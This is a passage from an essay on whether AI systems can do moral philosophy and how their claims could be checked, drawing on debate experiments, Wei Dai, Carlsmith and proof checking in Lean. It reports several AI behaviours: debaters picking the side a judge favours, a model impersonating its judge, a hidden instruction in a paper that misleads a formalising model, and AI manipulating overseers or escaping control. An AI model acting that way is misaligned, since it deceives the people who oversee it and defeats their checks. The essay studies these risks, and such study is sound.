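Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Rebuttals after the first criticism added no measurable benefit.

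Debate can also help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Reading a debate between AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for one claim whether or not it was true, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate mostly did not help weaker AI judges.

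Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 57.6% gives little reason to trust any one verdict. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined people's votes and weighted them by confidence. Judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right.

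All these experiments used questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, instead held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They first asked each model for its view several times, to see whether that view was stable. They then told the model that the judge probably held the opposite view, and let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but another model that compared the arguments directly rated their arguments against that view as better.

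Encouragingly, models find it harder to win a debate when they argue for a view they do not hold. But this helps a judge find the truth only if the models' own moral views are right, and the researchers had no answer key with which to test that. Kenton and colleagues concede that debate may work less well for value judgements, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when there is no objective answer.

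A debate about Quantity might go like this. Alice defends total utilitarianism. Bob objects that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Alice presents the nine-step proof and asks which step is wrong. Bob answers, as a lexical totalist would, that it is the step from level 6 to level 5. Alice replies with Thornley's argument about tiny risks.

The judge now understands the dispute much better and knows which claim it depends on. Each inference can be checked, in some cases by Lean. But the prime-number debate ended with a fact about the number 8, while this one ends with the judge deciding whether Bob's view of tiny risks is harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. Another careful judge could read the same transcript and decide the other way.

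### Lean's three jobs without Lean

Each of the proposed tests could do part of what Lean does in mathematics.

| Test | Filtering out bad answers | Supplying a training signal | Letting strangers accept a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ladder | Catches poor reasoning but passes well-argued mistakes | Yes, since developers can use every grade as a reward | Weak, because outsiders have to trust every generation of graders |
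| Shulman's plan | Removes unreliable ways of reasoning, though not particular moral answers | Yes, but only on checkable questions | Good for the test scores, which anyone can reproduce, but weak for the step to ethics |
| Agreement between systems | Exposes disputed answers but misses shared mistakes | Poor, since rewarding agreement teaches systems to predict each other | Good, if each side can build its own system and the mistakes are independent |
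| Debate | Catches mistakes that a judge can recognise once someone points them out | Yes, with the best experimental support, though only on checkable questions | Moderate, since outsiders can read the arguments but may judge them differently |

Bentham's Bulldog recommends using several of these methods and trusting the results where they agree. This is sensible because the methods have different weaknesses. A system that had only learned to flatter its graders might forecast badly, and a good forecaster with a bizarre moral view might lose debates. A system that passed every test would deserve more trust than one that passed none, and people could reasonably give it more say in moral questions on which careful people already mostly agree.

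When a decision depends on Quantity, several systems will most likely pass every test and still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of the best systems so that no single system's peculiarities determine the future. But someone would have to decide how much weight each view gets, and totalists and critical-level theorists would have reason to disagree about that too.

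## The view that ethics differs from mathematics in kind

AI systems that pass every proposed test may still disagree about Quantity. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who first became known for work on cryptography, thinks there is a more basic problem than a lack of good tests. Unlike mathematicians, philosophers cannot say explicitly what counts as a correct answer, so methods that automate mathematics may fail on philosophy.

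### No sign that an answer is final

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. A proof can end any dispute in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing gaps. Dai calls philosophy "the opposite of math" because some questions may remain open however many rounds there are.

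Dai compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idealised computer that can go back and change its output. It solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and that answer is correct, even if the machine never stops running. Suppose such a machine has to determine whether some equation has a solution in whole numbers. It writes "no" and starts trying numbers. If it ever finds a solution, it changes the answer to "yes". The final answer will be right either way, but someone who sees "no" after a million attempts cannot tell whether it will change. A mathematician might settle the question by proving that there is no solution. If Dai is right, philosophers have no equivalent of that proof and can only keep revising their answers, without knowing whether the current one is final.

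The dispute over Arrhenius's sixth theorem fits this description. Lexical totalism offered a way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result, but Thornley's argument about tiny risks then made it less attractive. A proof assistant cannot determine whether someone will later find a better reply.

Physicists cannot be sure that nobody will overturn their best theory, but they rely on it because experiments show how well it is doing so far. Philosophers have no equally good measure of their current theories, and this seems to separate philosophy from science more than the lack of a final answer does.

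### What a model might fail to learn

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose arguments, evaluate them, and change how they do both in response to arguments they have already encountered. For example, a student who reads Parfit might come to distrust intuitions about very large numbers and then think of different objections on another topic.

A developer might train a model to imitate only how philosophers evaluate arguments, and then search for the arguments the model rates most highly. Dai thinks this could work, but doubts that anyone can be confident of it without understanding what philosophers contribute by producing new arguments and by changing their outlook. Both would be hard for a model to learn, because there are few examples of really new arguments and nobody can directly observe how a philosopher's outlook changes.

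A model that imitates human evaluation would also be a much less reliable check than Lean's kernel. A powerful search could find arguments that exploit its mistakes, much as the model in Google DeepMind's debate experiment learned to impersonate its judge.

*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to its difficulty with drawing hands. At the time, image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers, partly because hands take up little space in most pictures and the systems had few good examples. Good philosophy is also a small part of what language models learn from, and a lot of unhelpful text is also called philosophy. But developers can improve the hands by taking more photographs and using what they know about anatomy, and they can see at a glance whether the pictures are better. Dai thinks these methods don't work for philosophy,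 because good examples are slow to produce, nobody can fully explain what makes them good, and progress is hard to recognise.

This is a little too pessimistic, since people can recognise some progress. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates at philosophy. But visible progress worries Dai too. In early 2024 almost nobody trusted AI with philosophy because it was obviously bad at it. If AI seemed to improve more than it had, many more people would trust it, and it could be hard to persuade them not to.

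### Fast science and slow philosophy

Dai worries that AI could give people enormous new powers before anyone knows how to use them well. If AI made it possible to settle other star systems within a few decades, planners could create the huge populations that totalists and critical-level theorists disagree about. An AI with distorted philosophy might choose confidently and give excellent-sounding reasons. Dai thinks a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste most of what the future could offer.

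Dai's preferred solution is to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as people now understand mathematical and scientific reasoning. A commenter on the 2019 post suggested, more modestly, to keep building better models of philosophical reasoning until they broadly agree with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that all the models could fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. It would be safer to put excellent philosophers and AI researchers somewhere they could think without a deadline, and let them decide when to delegate. This would remove some of the pressure to act without a checker, though it would not produce one.

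AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is one attempt at the kind of account Dai wants. It treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to break a subject down into useful higher-level concepts, and proposes to formalise the algorithms behind that ability. This captures part of what philosophers do. Lexical totalism, for instance, divides welfare into higher and lower goods. But someone can find that division useful and still not know whether any amount of mild pleasure could make up for a loss of autonomy.

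Dai was surprised by how few people worked on the problem. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes the positions of four acquaintances, none of whom seemed to be working mainly on it. One expected the first well-behaved advanced AI to create digital copies of human minds, which could do the philosophy. Another was too busy to discuss an unpublished idea that seemed almost certain to work.

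### Williamson's case that philosophy is not special

Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers exaggerate how unusual their subject is. In his 2025–6 lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?*, he says "science" can mean either natural science or any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. He thinks philosophy, like mathematics and history, is a science only in the broader sense. He calls the belief that philosophy is unlike everything else a "somewhat narcissistic delusion". In *Philosophical Methodology*, Stoljar (2025) reads a recent book by John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau as developing a version of Williamson's view.

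Williamson thinks philosophers have plenty of evidence, including logical proofs, common-sense knowledge, real and imaginary cases, and anything they can learn from other sciences. In his view, a person's evidence is everything that person knows. In *Good as usual* (2025), he argues that people can know about norms and values in much the same way as they know about other features of reality. If so, someone who knows that average utilitarianism is false can use this as evidence, just as a historian can use a letter.

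Two historians who disagree about a battle can usually agree on what a letter says. A totalist and a critic of totalism, however, disagree about whether anyone knows that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, so they also disagree about what the evidence is. Counting opinions would not resolve this. As Williamson points out, asking people whether capital punishment is permissible shows what they think, not whether it is permissible.

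Williamson also thinks philosophers have the wrong idea of progress. They look for laws without exceptions, while scientists often make progress by building better models, which are deliberately simplified. Astronomers can treat planets as single points, and pointing out that the Earth is not a point doesn't refute them. AI systems could build and compare such models quickly, and population ethics already has some, such as the whole-number welfare scale in the nine-step proof. But astronomers can test whether their simplification matters by checking it against the planets' observed positions, while the dispute between totalists and lexical totalists is about whether the whole-number scale leaves out something important.

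### The challenge to produce a formula

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts Williamson's view with Dai's. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, AI systems that can do science should be able to do philosophy. If philosophy also advances through small contributions from thousands of people, as Williamson thinks, many copies of an AI system could work on it in parallel. The post still concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

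Dai replied by asking why nobody has a formal account of philosophy. Logic and set theory provide one for mathematics, and Solomonoff induction provides one for science. Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far and giving more weight to shorter programs. No real computer can run it exactly, but it is a precise description of what ideal learning from evidence might look like. Dai concedes that these accounts are far from perfect, but knows of nothing remotely like them for philosophy. Dai thinks a good understanding of mathematics and science helps people formalise them, make faster progress in them and build AI that is good at them.

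This is a fair challenge, but it does not show that AI will be bad at philosophy. Scientists made great progress before anyone had thought of Solomonoff induction, and historians find things out without a formula for good history. Language models don't learn science by running through every possible program either. The challenge has more force against checking. Lean's kernel can check proofs because logicians had already written down exactly which steps a proof may take. Without similar rules for ethics, people might not be able to tell if a system became very good at moral philosophy.

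Another LessWrong commenter objected that calling philosophy a science doesn't show whether AI can automate it. The commenter argued that most of Williamson's claims would sound much the same with "religion" in place of "philosophy", and that what matters for AI is whether a subject gives clear feedback. This is a good reason not to infer much from the word "science", but it is less damaging to Williamson's whole case, which goes through supposed differences between philosophy and the sciences and argues that each is mistaken or unimportant. Feedback seems to be the difference that matters most for automation, and it may be especially poor in philosophy. One participant compared philosophy to finding the best chess move, which can be as hard to check as to find.

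A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* suggested that philosophy also differs from mathematics because geometers make progress by agreeing on definitions of points and lines and then moving on, whereas how to draw categories is itself a question for philosophers. The post's author replied that every science relies on concepts that might be flawed, so this is at most a difference of degree. Even so, the difference is large. Mathematicians agree about which groups the long definitions of the sporadic groups should describe, while philosophers may never agree about the single line `welfare : ℕ`.

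### Philosophy as a human practice

Dai worries that nobody can state the standard for good philosophy. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, considers the possibility that part of the standard depends on facts about people. He sees philosophy partly as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for example. People may still care a great deal that the extension is recognisably theirs, even if they cannot describe how they would make it.

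If ethics differs from mathematics in kind, teaching an AI system ethics would be less like teaching it physics and more like raising it in a particular culture. Intelligent aliens might arrive at our mathematics, and at similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, but not at our ethics. Carlsmith raises this as a possibility and does not claim to have shown it. Even if it were true, ethics would not be arbitrary, because a child who grows up in a practice can still apply it badly, and the people who taught the child can often point out the mistake.

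Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems will have to extend. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric, and a very capable system would face much stranger cases. It could not always settle them by asking people for guidance. Suppose it can predict that people will approve of a plan if it is described one way and reject it if it is described another way. The system would then decide their answer by choosing a description, and it needed to ask them whether that kind of choice is manipulative.

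Carlsmith thinks some people exaggerate how much philosophy a safe AI system needs. A system does not need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that it should not kill everyone, escape human control or lie about its aims. In many other cases, it can ask when it is unsure. People often make philosophical mistakes, including about what counts as dishonest, but these are catastrophic only if they put civilisation permanently on the wrong path. Carlsmith would therefore build systems that follow instructions and do not go rogue, and then use them to help with harder questions, such as how to govern space settlement. He worries that the problem of manipulation cannot be put off in this way, because the systems that help with this work could already be manipulating the people they work for.

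Dai replied that *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* underestimates the difficulties. Having people write and grade examples is slow and expensive, and their judgements may become unreliable once a much more capable system is trying to satisfy them. A system might seem good at philosophy without having learned everything important about how people do it. If AI turned out to lag behind in philosophy only after it had surpassed people at most things, it could be too late to stop. Dai later noted that the systems themselves might avert this by realising that they were bad at philosophy and seeing why this called for a pause, but Dai expects them to lack that kind of judgement by default.

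Dai also questions whether "human-like" is the right target, because people disagree so much about philosophy that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else, or try to reproduce the whole range of human views or some compromise between them, but Dai finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith had already compared the question of whose philosophy to use with the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow, but he answers neither. This is a reasonable limit for an essay about how to steer AI, but a government that relied on such a system would have to choose.

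Carlsmith's limits are convincing for the most obvious dangers. Stopping an AI system from lying about its aims doesn't require knowing whether Quantity is true. A plan to settle other star systems might depend on Quantity, but people could postpone the plan. The disagreement with Dai is therefore largely about whether people will have the time and control to postpone such decisions.

### What would there be to check?

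Mathematicians have never agreed on whether numbers exist independently of people. The proof checker Lean works either way, because it checks proofs from axioms mathematicians are willing to use. Ethics has no comparable list of axioms, so the requirements for a moral checker would depend much more on what makes a moral claim true.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If Quantity is such a claim, a checker would need reliable access to a fact that no vote or agreement could change. *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021) reports a long-standing impression that objections to moral realism are much weaker than people usually suppose. But even a complete defence of realism would not provide a checker, because showing that moral facts exist does not show how to detect them.

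The most obvious way to reach moral facts is through careful human judgement. It is fallible, but so is eyesight, and people still know a great deal by looking. But people could test a moral checker, like an answer key for ethics questions, only on cases they already agree about. If the checker then gave an answer that everyone found absurd, the answer might be a discovery or the checker might be broken.

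Clarke-Doane (2026) raises a further problem for realists in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Even someone who knows all the facts about what they ought to do may have to decide what to do, including whether to be guided by those facts. In practice, most people who became convinced that a plan was seriously wrong would treat that as a strong reason against it. But if Clarke-Doane is right, a certificate that a totalist future is best would not completely settle whether to create it.

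Moral truth might instead depend on what people would want or approve of if they were well informed and had thought carefully. A checker would then have to predict those attitudes, and part of that work could be tested. For example, an AI system could predict how 200 volunteers would judge Quantity after a month of reading and discussion, and researchers could compare the predictions with the volunteers' actual judgments. A poll of what people think now would not be enough, because they might change their minds after learning and thinking more.

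Accurate predictions might not give a single answer, though. Suppose most volunteers would accept Quantity if they studied it before learning that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but reject it if they learned this first. A system could predict both results perfectly, but someone would still have to decide which order counts as ideal, or how to combine the results. Someone would also have to decide when the volunteers had thought for long enough, which is the problem of the machine that may always change its answer. And if totalists and critical-level theorists still disagreed after ideal reflection, each view might be correct for the people who held it. The checker could report this accurately without settling which population a government should aim for.

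The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about whether Quantity is true. A checker could then certify only that a set of moral views is coherent, which Lean and Isabelle can already help with. Totalism and critical-level theory could both pass, and so could a consistent theory that approved of cruelty. The checker would have missed nothing, because there would be no further fact to detect. People could still reject the cruel theory because of their own values, but they would not be correcting a factual mistake.

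A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspected that there is no right way to do philosophy in general, just as there are no right preferences. Dai accepted that this was possible and wished more people would study it. Another commenter thought it would make the work more urgent, because if no correct method exists for a smarter system to discover, people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to that system.

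Nobody has a checker for choosing between these accounts of moral truth either, but people building tests for moral reasoning can start with those that would be useful on more than one account. Checking for contradictions helps on all of them. Predicting what people would conclude after careful thought is directly relevant if moral truth depends on those conclusions. It is also useful if realism is true and careful thought tends to bring people closer to the facts. If there are no moral facts, such predictions could still help people avoid choices they would later regret.

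## The view that understanding matters more than a verified answer

Some philosophers think people could lose something important by delegating a moral question to AI, even if there were a reliable test for moral claims and the AI's answer passed it, because they wouldn't understand why the answer was right. Mathematicians are already having a similar debate, now that AI produces correct proofs faster than anyone can absorb them.

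### What mathematicians want from a proof

The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was his own early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved so many striking theorems so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. The theorems were correct, but Thurston thought people left partly because his papers were hard to learn from.

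In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) use Thurston's idea to explain how experts judge a proof before they have checked every step. A good proof usually has a story that shows the reader which step matters most, which ideas are new and which parts are routine. Mathematicians need this story to tell whether the method would work elsewhere. It also makes a proof more trustworthy, because someone who knows the strategy can often repair a misplaced sign. Lean's kernel doesn't take the story into account when it checks a proof. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to meet more and more cases where a theorem can be proved without the reasoning people need to discover and understand the proof.

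A proof can pass a check without giving insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came without a paper, is an extreme case. But AI proofs can also be illuminating, as the short one for Erdős problem 1196 was.

In June 2026 a working group that grew out of a conference in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration values proofs for showing why a conclusion is true as well as for making it certain. It also says that doing mathematics gives people the judgement they need to use results well and ask good new questions. It warns that researchers may start choosing problems because AI can solve them, and that people may permanently lose their broader understanding of the field. One suggestion is that mathematical organisations could require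 a human description of the central argument whenever automated tools produced it.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published their own declaration. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics only a week earlier. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, the medallists complain that AI companies measure success by solved problems, when solving a problem is only a means to understanding and a rough sign of it. In the past, a solution usually came with a new idea, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified, sometimes for decades, until they could teach it to students. The medallists worry that rapidly producing verdicts of "true" or "false" could leave nobody to do this work.

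In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI system's proof may also take "a village of mathematicians."

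This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one person must be able to hold a whole proof in mind. But people wrote the classification, so nearly every part of it was once understood by someone. The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, could contain long stretches that nobody has ever understood.

The two declarations also rest on two different reasons for valuing understanding. The first is that people need it to use mathematics and find new questions. This reason would weaken if AI became good at those tasks too. The second is that understanding is the purpose of mathematics. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) calls expanding it the "primary goal" of theoretical mathematics. Better AI would not weaken the second reason, but that reason matters little to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true.

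### Two arguments against relying on checks

Tanswell and Berg (2025) make a stronger claim in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. They think language models' proofs will never give people properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become and even if people or computers check the proofs.

Tanswell and Berg do not deny that people could be justified in believing the theorems. An expert's word can justify belief in a theorem, and so can the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. Repeating the test makes the chance of a mistake as small as the user likes, possibly smaller than the chance of a mistake in an ordinary proof. Mathematicians still don't count the result as a proof, so they conclude that proof must offer something besides reliability.

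Their first argument adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition until the total passes some enormous number and different answers after that. Suppose a model has done a billion sums correctly, all below that number. Its record fits quus as well as addition, so we can't tell from it which one the model will follow for larger totals. The same could be true of any mathematical concept or rule of inference. People also learn from a limited number of examples, but Tanswell and Berg think it is reasonable to expect them to go on in the same way because they share a biology and culture that language models lack.

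The second argument is that a machine's work is hard for people to check. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person whom a machine assists, and "reverse centaur" for a person who assists a machine, such as a driver who has to watch a car's autopilot and step in when it fails. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, and staying alert gets harder as models improve and mistakes become rarer. Mathematicians know where their colleagues tend to slip, but a language model can make a mistake in a line that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and do so in fluent, confident prose.

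Lean could solve both problems if proofs were reliably translated into it, but Tanswell and Berg point out that a language model may mistranslate a proof. Lean's acceptance or rejection of the translation therefore doesn't show whether the original proof is right. A cheat could even hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to formalise an easier theorem. Someone would have to check the formal version for such problems, and that person would again be a reverse centaur.

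These are real problems when an AI system translates a prose argument, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes paper, but not when it proves a statement that people have already written and vetted, as number theorists had done for the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude had confused addition with quus somewhere in that proof, the kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the confusion, without anyone having to watch for it. Hidden instructions also have no effect on a kernel. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making much the same point about theorems that people have already stated, but their reply is mostly about translation. Their worry does apply when AI also writes the definitions, as it did for the sporadic groups.

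Tanswell and Berg's case is stronger for prose. People may need AI help to read papers like the ones OpenAI released in October, and readers who use AI to check AI still have the same problem. But experts found the sign error in three of those papers, so human checking can still catch mistakes. Tanswell and Berg's evidence about models' mistakes comes largely from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which were far weaker than the models of late 2026, though they designed their main arguments to hold even as models improve.

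The remaining claim is that a certificate from Lean, however reliable, gives the wrong kind of justification. But if the difference has nothing to do with reliability, it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. That person does miss out on understanding, which Tanswell and Berg name as the other main purpose of a proof.

The puzzle about quus is more troubling in ethics. An AI system might agree with careful people about which outcomes are better in every case involving up to ten billion people, and then apply a different standard to larger populations. People could catch a similar deviation in addition because they have an exact definition to check it against. They have no agreed definition of a better population, and shared biology and culture have not settled the dispute between totalists and critical-level theorists. So people might not be able to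 tell whether the system had departed from their concept or correctly extended it to cases they had never thought through.

### Philosophy as a store of truths

On 7 October 2026 the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science adopted a policy on AI that gives understanding as one of its reasons. The policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding rather than just producing truths. Authors must declare any use of AI. The editors may reject a paper without review if AI generated its arguments, proofs or examples, or summarised other people's work. Authors may use AI to suggest reading, and perhaps to write code for formal models. The editors call the policy precautionary and expect to revise it.

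Suppose an AI system found a sharper version of one of Arrhenius's theorems, Lean confirmed the proof, and the proof was as easy to follow as the nine-step one. A journal with this policy would probably reject the paper, even though readers could learn as much from it as from a proof that a person had found. So the aim of cultivating understanding does not by itself justify the restriction. It better supports a narrower concern, that authors who leave the hard thinking to AI will understand less themselves. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt propose nearly the opposite policy, under which journals would consider AI-written papers as long as at least one person sponsored each one.

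In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman argues against the idea that philosophers' main job is to accumulate important truths. Its defenders often say that nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered if it worked. Kaufman replies that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia, so they are never going to accumulate these truths. Kaufman thinks that philosophy is closer to literature than to science, that a philosopher's work expresses a particular outlook and voice, and that subjects such as beauty and obligation involve feelings that software doesn't have.

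Several people disputed this in the comments. One argued that philosophy looks stagnant because questions leave the subject once it answers them. Philosophers once asked whether matter consists of atoms and how organised living things could arise without a designer. The same commenter thought rejecting slavery was permanent progress in ethics. Another was less confident and warned that a moral consensus can reverse quickly. But a reversal would not show that the earlier consensus was mistaken.

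A.B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested a middle position in which philosophers accumulate results about which versions of a theory fail, and why, even when they don't settle the main question. AI could be very good at this, since much of the work is testing many versions of a view against many objections. In population ethics, for example, philosophers still disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion, but thanks to Arrhenius and Thornley they know much more about what they would have to give up to avoid it.

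Kaufman's account also fits some uses of philosophy better than others. Someone who reads Plato for pleasure may care a great deal about whose voice they are reading, but a health official deciding which patients should get a scarce drug has more reason to care whether the argument is good. One commenter offered a version of the objection that does not depend on Kaufman's pessimism. Even if philosophy aims at truth, the commenter argued, philosophers may gain more from working out a problem themselves, alone or with others, than from the time AI would save.

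### Whether authorship is evidence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a different reason for wanting human authors. In remarks quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often cannot judge the details of an argument outside their specialty, so they need evidence of its quality before they have fully assessed it. Schwitzgebel thinks a text by a human expert is more likely to deserve attention, partly because experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. Having an author approve an AI draft is not enough, because people easily accept phrases they would never have written.

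One commenter said they had always assumed that a difficult passage by a person made sense and was worth the effort of working through, but they did not have that confidence when reading difficult passages written by Claude.

The philosopher Dale Miller replied that authorship matters much less once a good journal has published a paper, because publication is already strong evidence that the paper is worth reading. Another commenter answered that published papers vary widely in quality, even at top journals. How much authorship still matters depends on how good the review is. As an invented example, suppose half of experts' papers and a tenth of AI-written papers are good, and reviewers accept 80% of good papers from either source. The table gives the chance that an accepted paper is good.

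| Share of bad papers that reviewers accept | Written by an expert | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 47% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A reader has good reason to prefer the expert's paper when reviewers are mediocre, but little reason when they are very good. The last row describes a perfect proof checker, which lets a reader judge whether a theorem is true without considering who wrote the proof. Schwitzgebel's argument therefore applies mainly when people lack a reliable checker. It gives them a reason to be wary of AI-written ethics now, but that reason would weaken if AI systems built up a good record, and it would not apply to an answer that had already passed a reliable test.

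### Taking a moral view on someone's word

An engineer can use a theorem without following its proof, and most people see nothing wrong with that. Moral philosophers have long debated whether someone can take a moral view on trust in the same way. They call this the problem of moral testimony.

Many people find it odd for a man to stop eating meat because a friend he considers wise tells him it is wrong, when he has no idea why it might be. They would see nothing odd in his taking the friend's word about which mushrooms are poisonous. The philosopher Alison Hills accepts that the man might now know that eating meat is wrong, but she thinks he lacks moral understanding, which involves being able to explain why something is wrong and to apply the same reasons to new cases. Hills thinks understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons, and the man cannot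 act on reasons he has not grasped.

The last commenter on Kaufman's piece makes a similar point about sexual violence. An AI system could give a fairly complete account of why rape is wrong, but the commenter thinks that working it out, alone or in conversation, can also change how someone sees vulnerable women. Reading another person's explanation can presumably change people too, so this is a better argument against accepting a verdict without an explanation than against learning from AI.

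David Enoch defends taking moral advice on trust. Suppose a voter has supported several wars and later regretted each of them, while a friend judged every one correctly from the start. When the next war comes, the voter could rely on their own judgement again. But if that judgement is more likely to be wrong than the friend's, relying on it puts other people at greater risk. Enoch accepts that moral understanding is valuable, but he doesn't think people should run a higher risk of wronging others to gain it.

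Enoch's argument seems right when the adviser is more reliable, but it is hard to know when that is the case. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that people can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but have nothing similarly independent with which to compare a moral adviser's verdicts. The voter relied on later regrets, but those were moral judgements too. AI systems that give moral advice have the same problem of the missing checker.

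Ethics might also need understanding more than mathematics does for a practical reason. The conditions under which a theorem holds are part of its statement, so an engineer who knows that a theorem applies only to right-angled triangles can use it safely without knowing the proof. Moral advice rarely includes all its exceptions. Suppose Ann is on her way to a lunch she promised to attend, and an adviser tells her to break the promise. The adviser's reason is that a child is drowning. If a lifeguard reaches the child first, Ann should go to lunch, but she can work that out only if she knows the reason for the advice. A system that gave verdicts without reasons would have to foresee every such change or stay available to advise her about each one.

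This reason is weaker for the largest questions in population ethics. Quantity is an exact principle, and a government that had learned it was true could apply it without knowing why. The government would still have to justify its decisions to the people affected, who might reasonably want more than an assurance that an AI system had passed its tests. But engineers ask the public to accept bridges on similar terms, so the strength of this objection would depend on how much people trusted the tests.

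### When people need an answer first

Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant share of philosophical research, and welcomes it. He thinks philosophy will become a capital-intensive subject, in which spending more on computing produces better results. He grants that AI-generated philosophy is often badly written and preoccupied with minor points, and that there is no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He is optimistic because philosophical questions depend on each other, and no person can follow all the relevant debates. A question in metaphysics, for example, may depend on an issue in the theory of meaning or in physics. AI systems could find these connections, translate published theories into formal languages and search for counterexamples on a scale people could not manage.

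Strohmaier sees the most promise in areas where verification is possible, such as decision theory. In other areas, he thinks AI systems could work through thousands of possible positions to find which can reach a rational equilibrium. This would be a large-scale version of the search that Rawls doubted anyone could complete. It could increase people's understanding if it produced a readable map of the positions. If it produced a long defence of each one instead, philosophers would be in the same situation as the mathematicians facing OpenAI's 722 papers.

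Clay and Ontiveros write in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. Kaufman reports that the philosopher who published an AI-written article in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* has since gone further, arguing that researchers have a duty to use every resource that would improve their work.

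The best argument for accepting answers that nobody yet understands is that some decisions cannot wait. During an epidemic, a hospital with ten ventilators and thirty patients has to choose tonight whether to favour those most likely to survive or those with the most years ahead of them. If the doctors had good evidence that an AI system judged such cases better than they did, refusing its advice until they understood it could mean wronging some of the patients. They could study the reasons afterwards and change the rule before the next epidemic. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has yet proved.

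The argument from urgency is weaker for decisions that people can postpone but not reverse, such as whether to fill other star systems with huge populations. If planners acted and later found a mistake in the argument for doing so, the populations would already exist.

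## Can people recognise good moral philosophy written by a machine?

Planners who had to act on an AI system's moral argument would first want to know whether it was good, though perhaps none of them could write a comparable one. Both the ladder of graders and debate before a weaker judge depend on people's ability to judge such arguments. If judging moral philosophy is much easier than producing it, people could supervise AI systems that are better philosophers than they are. If it is about as hard, both tests would become unreliable soon after the systems surpassed their judges.

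### Parfit and the best move in chess

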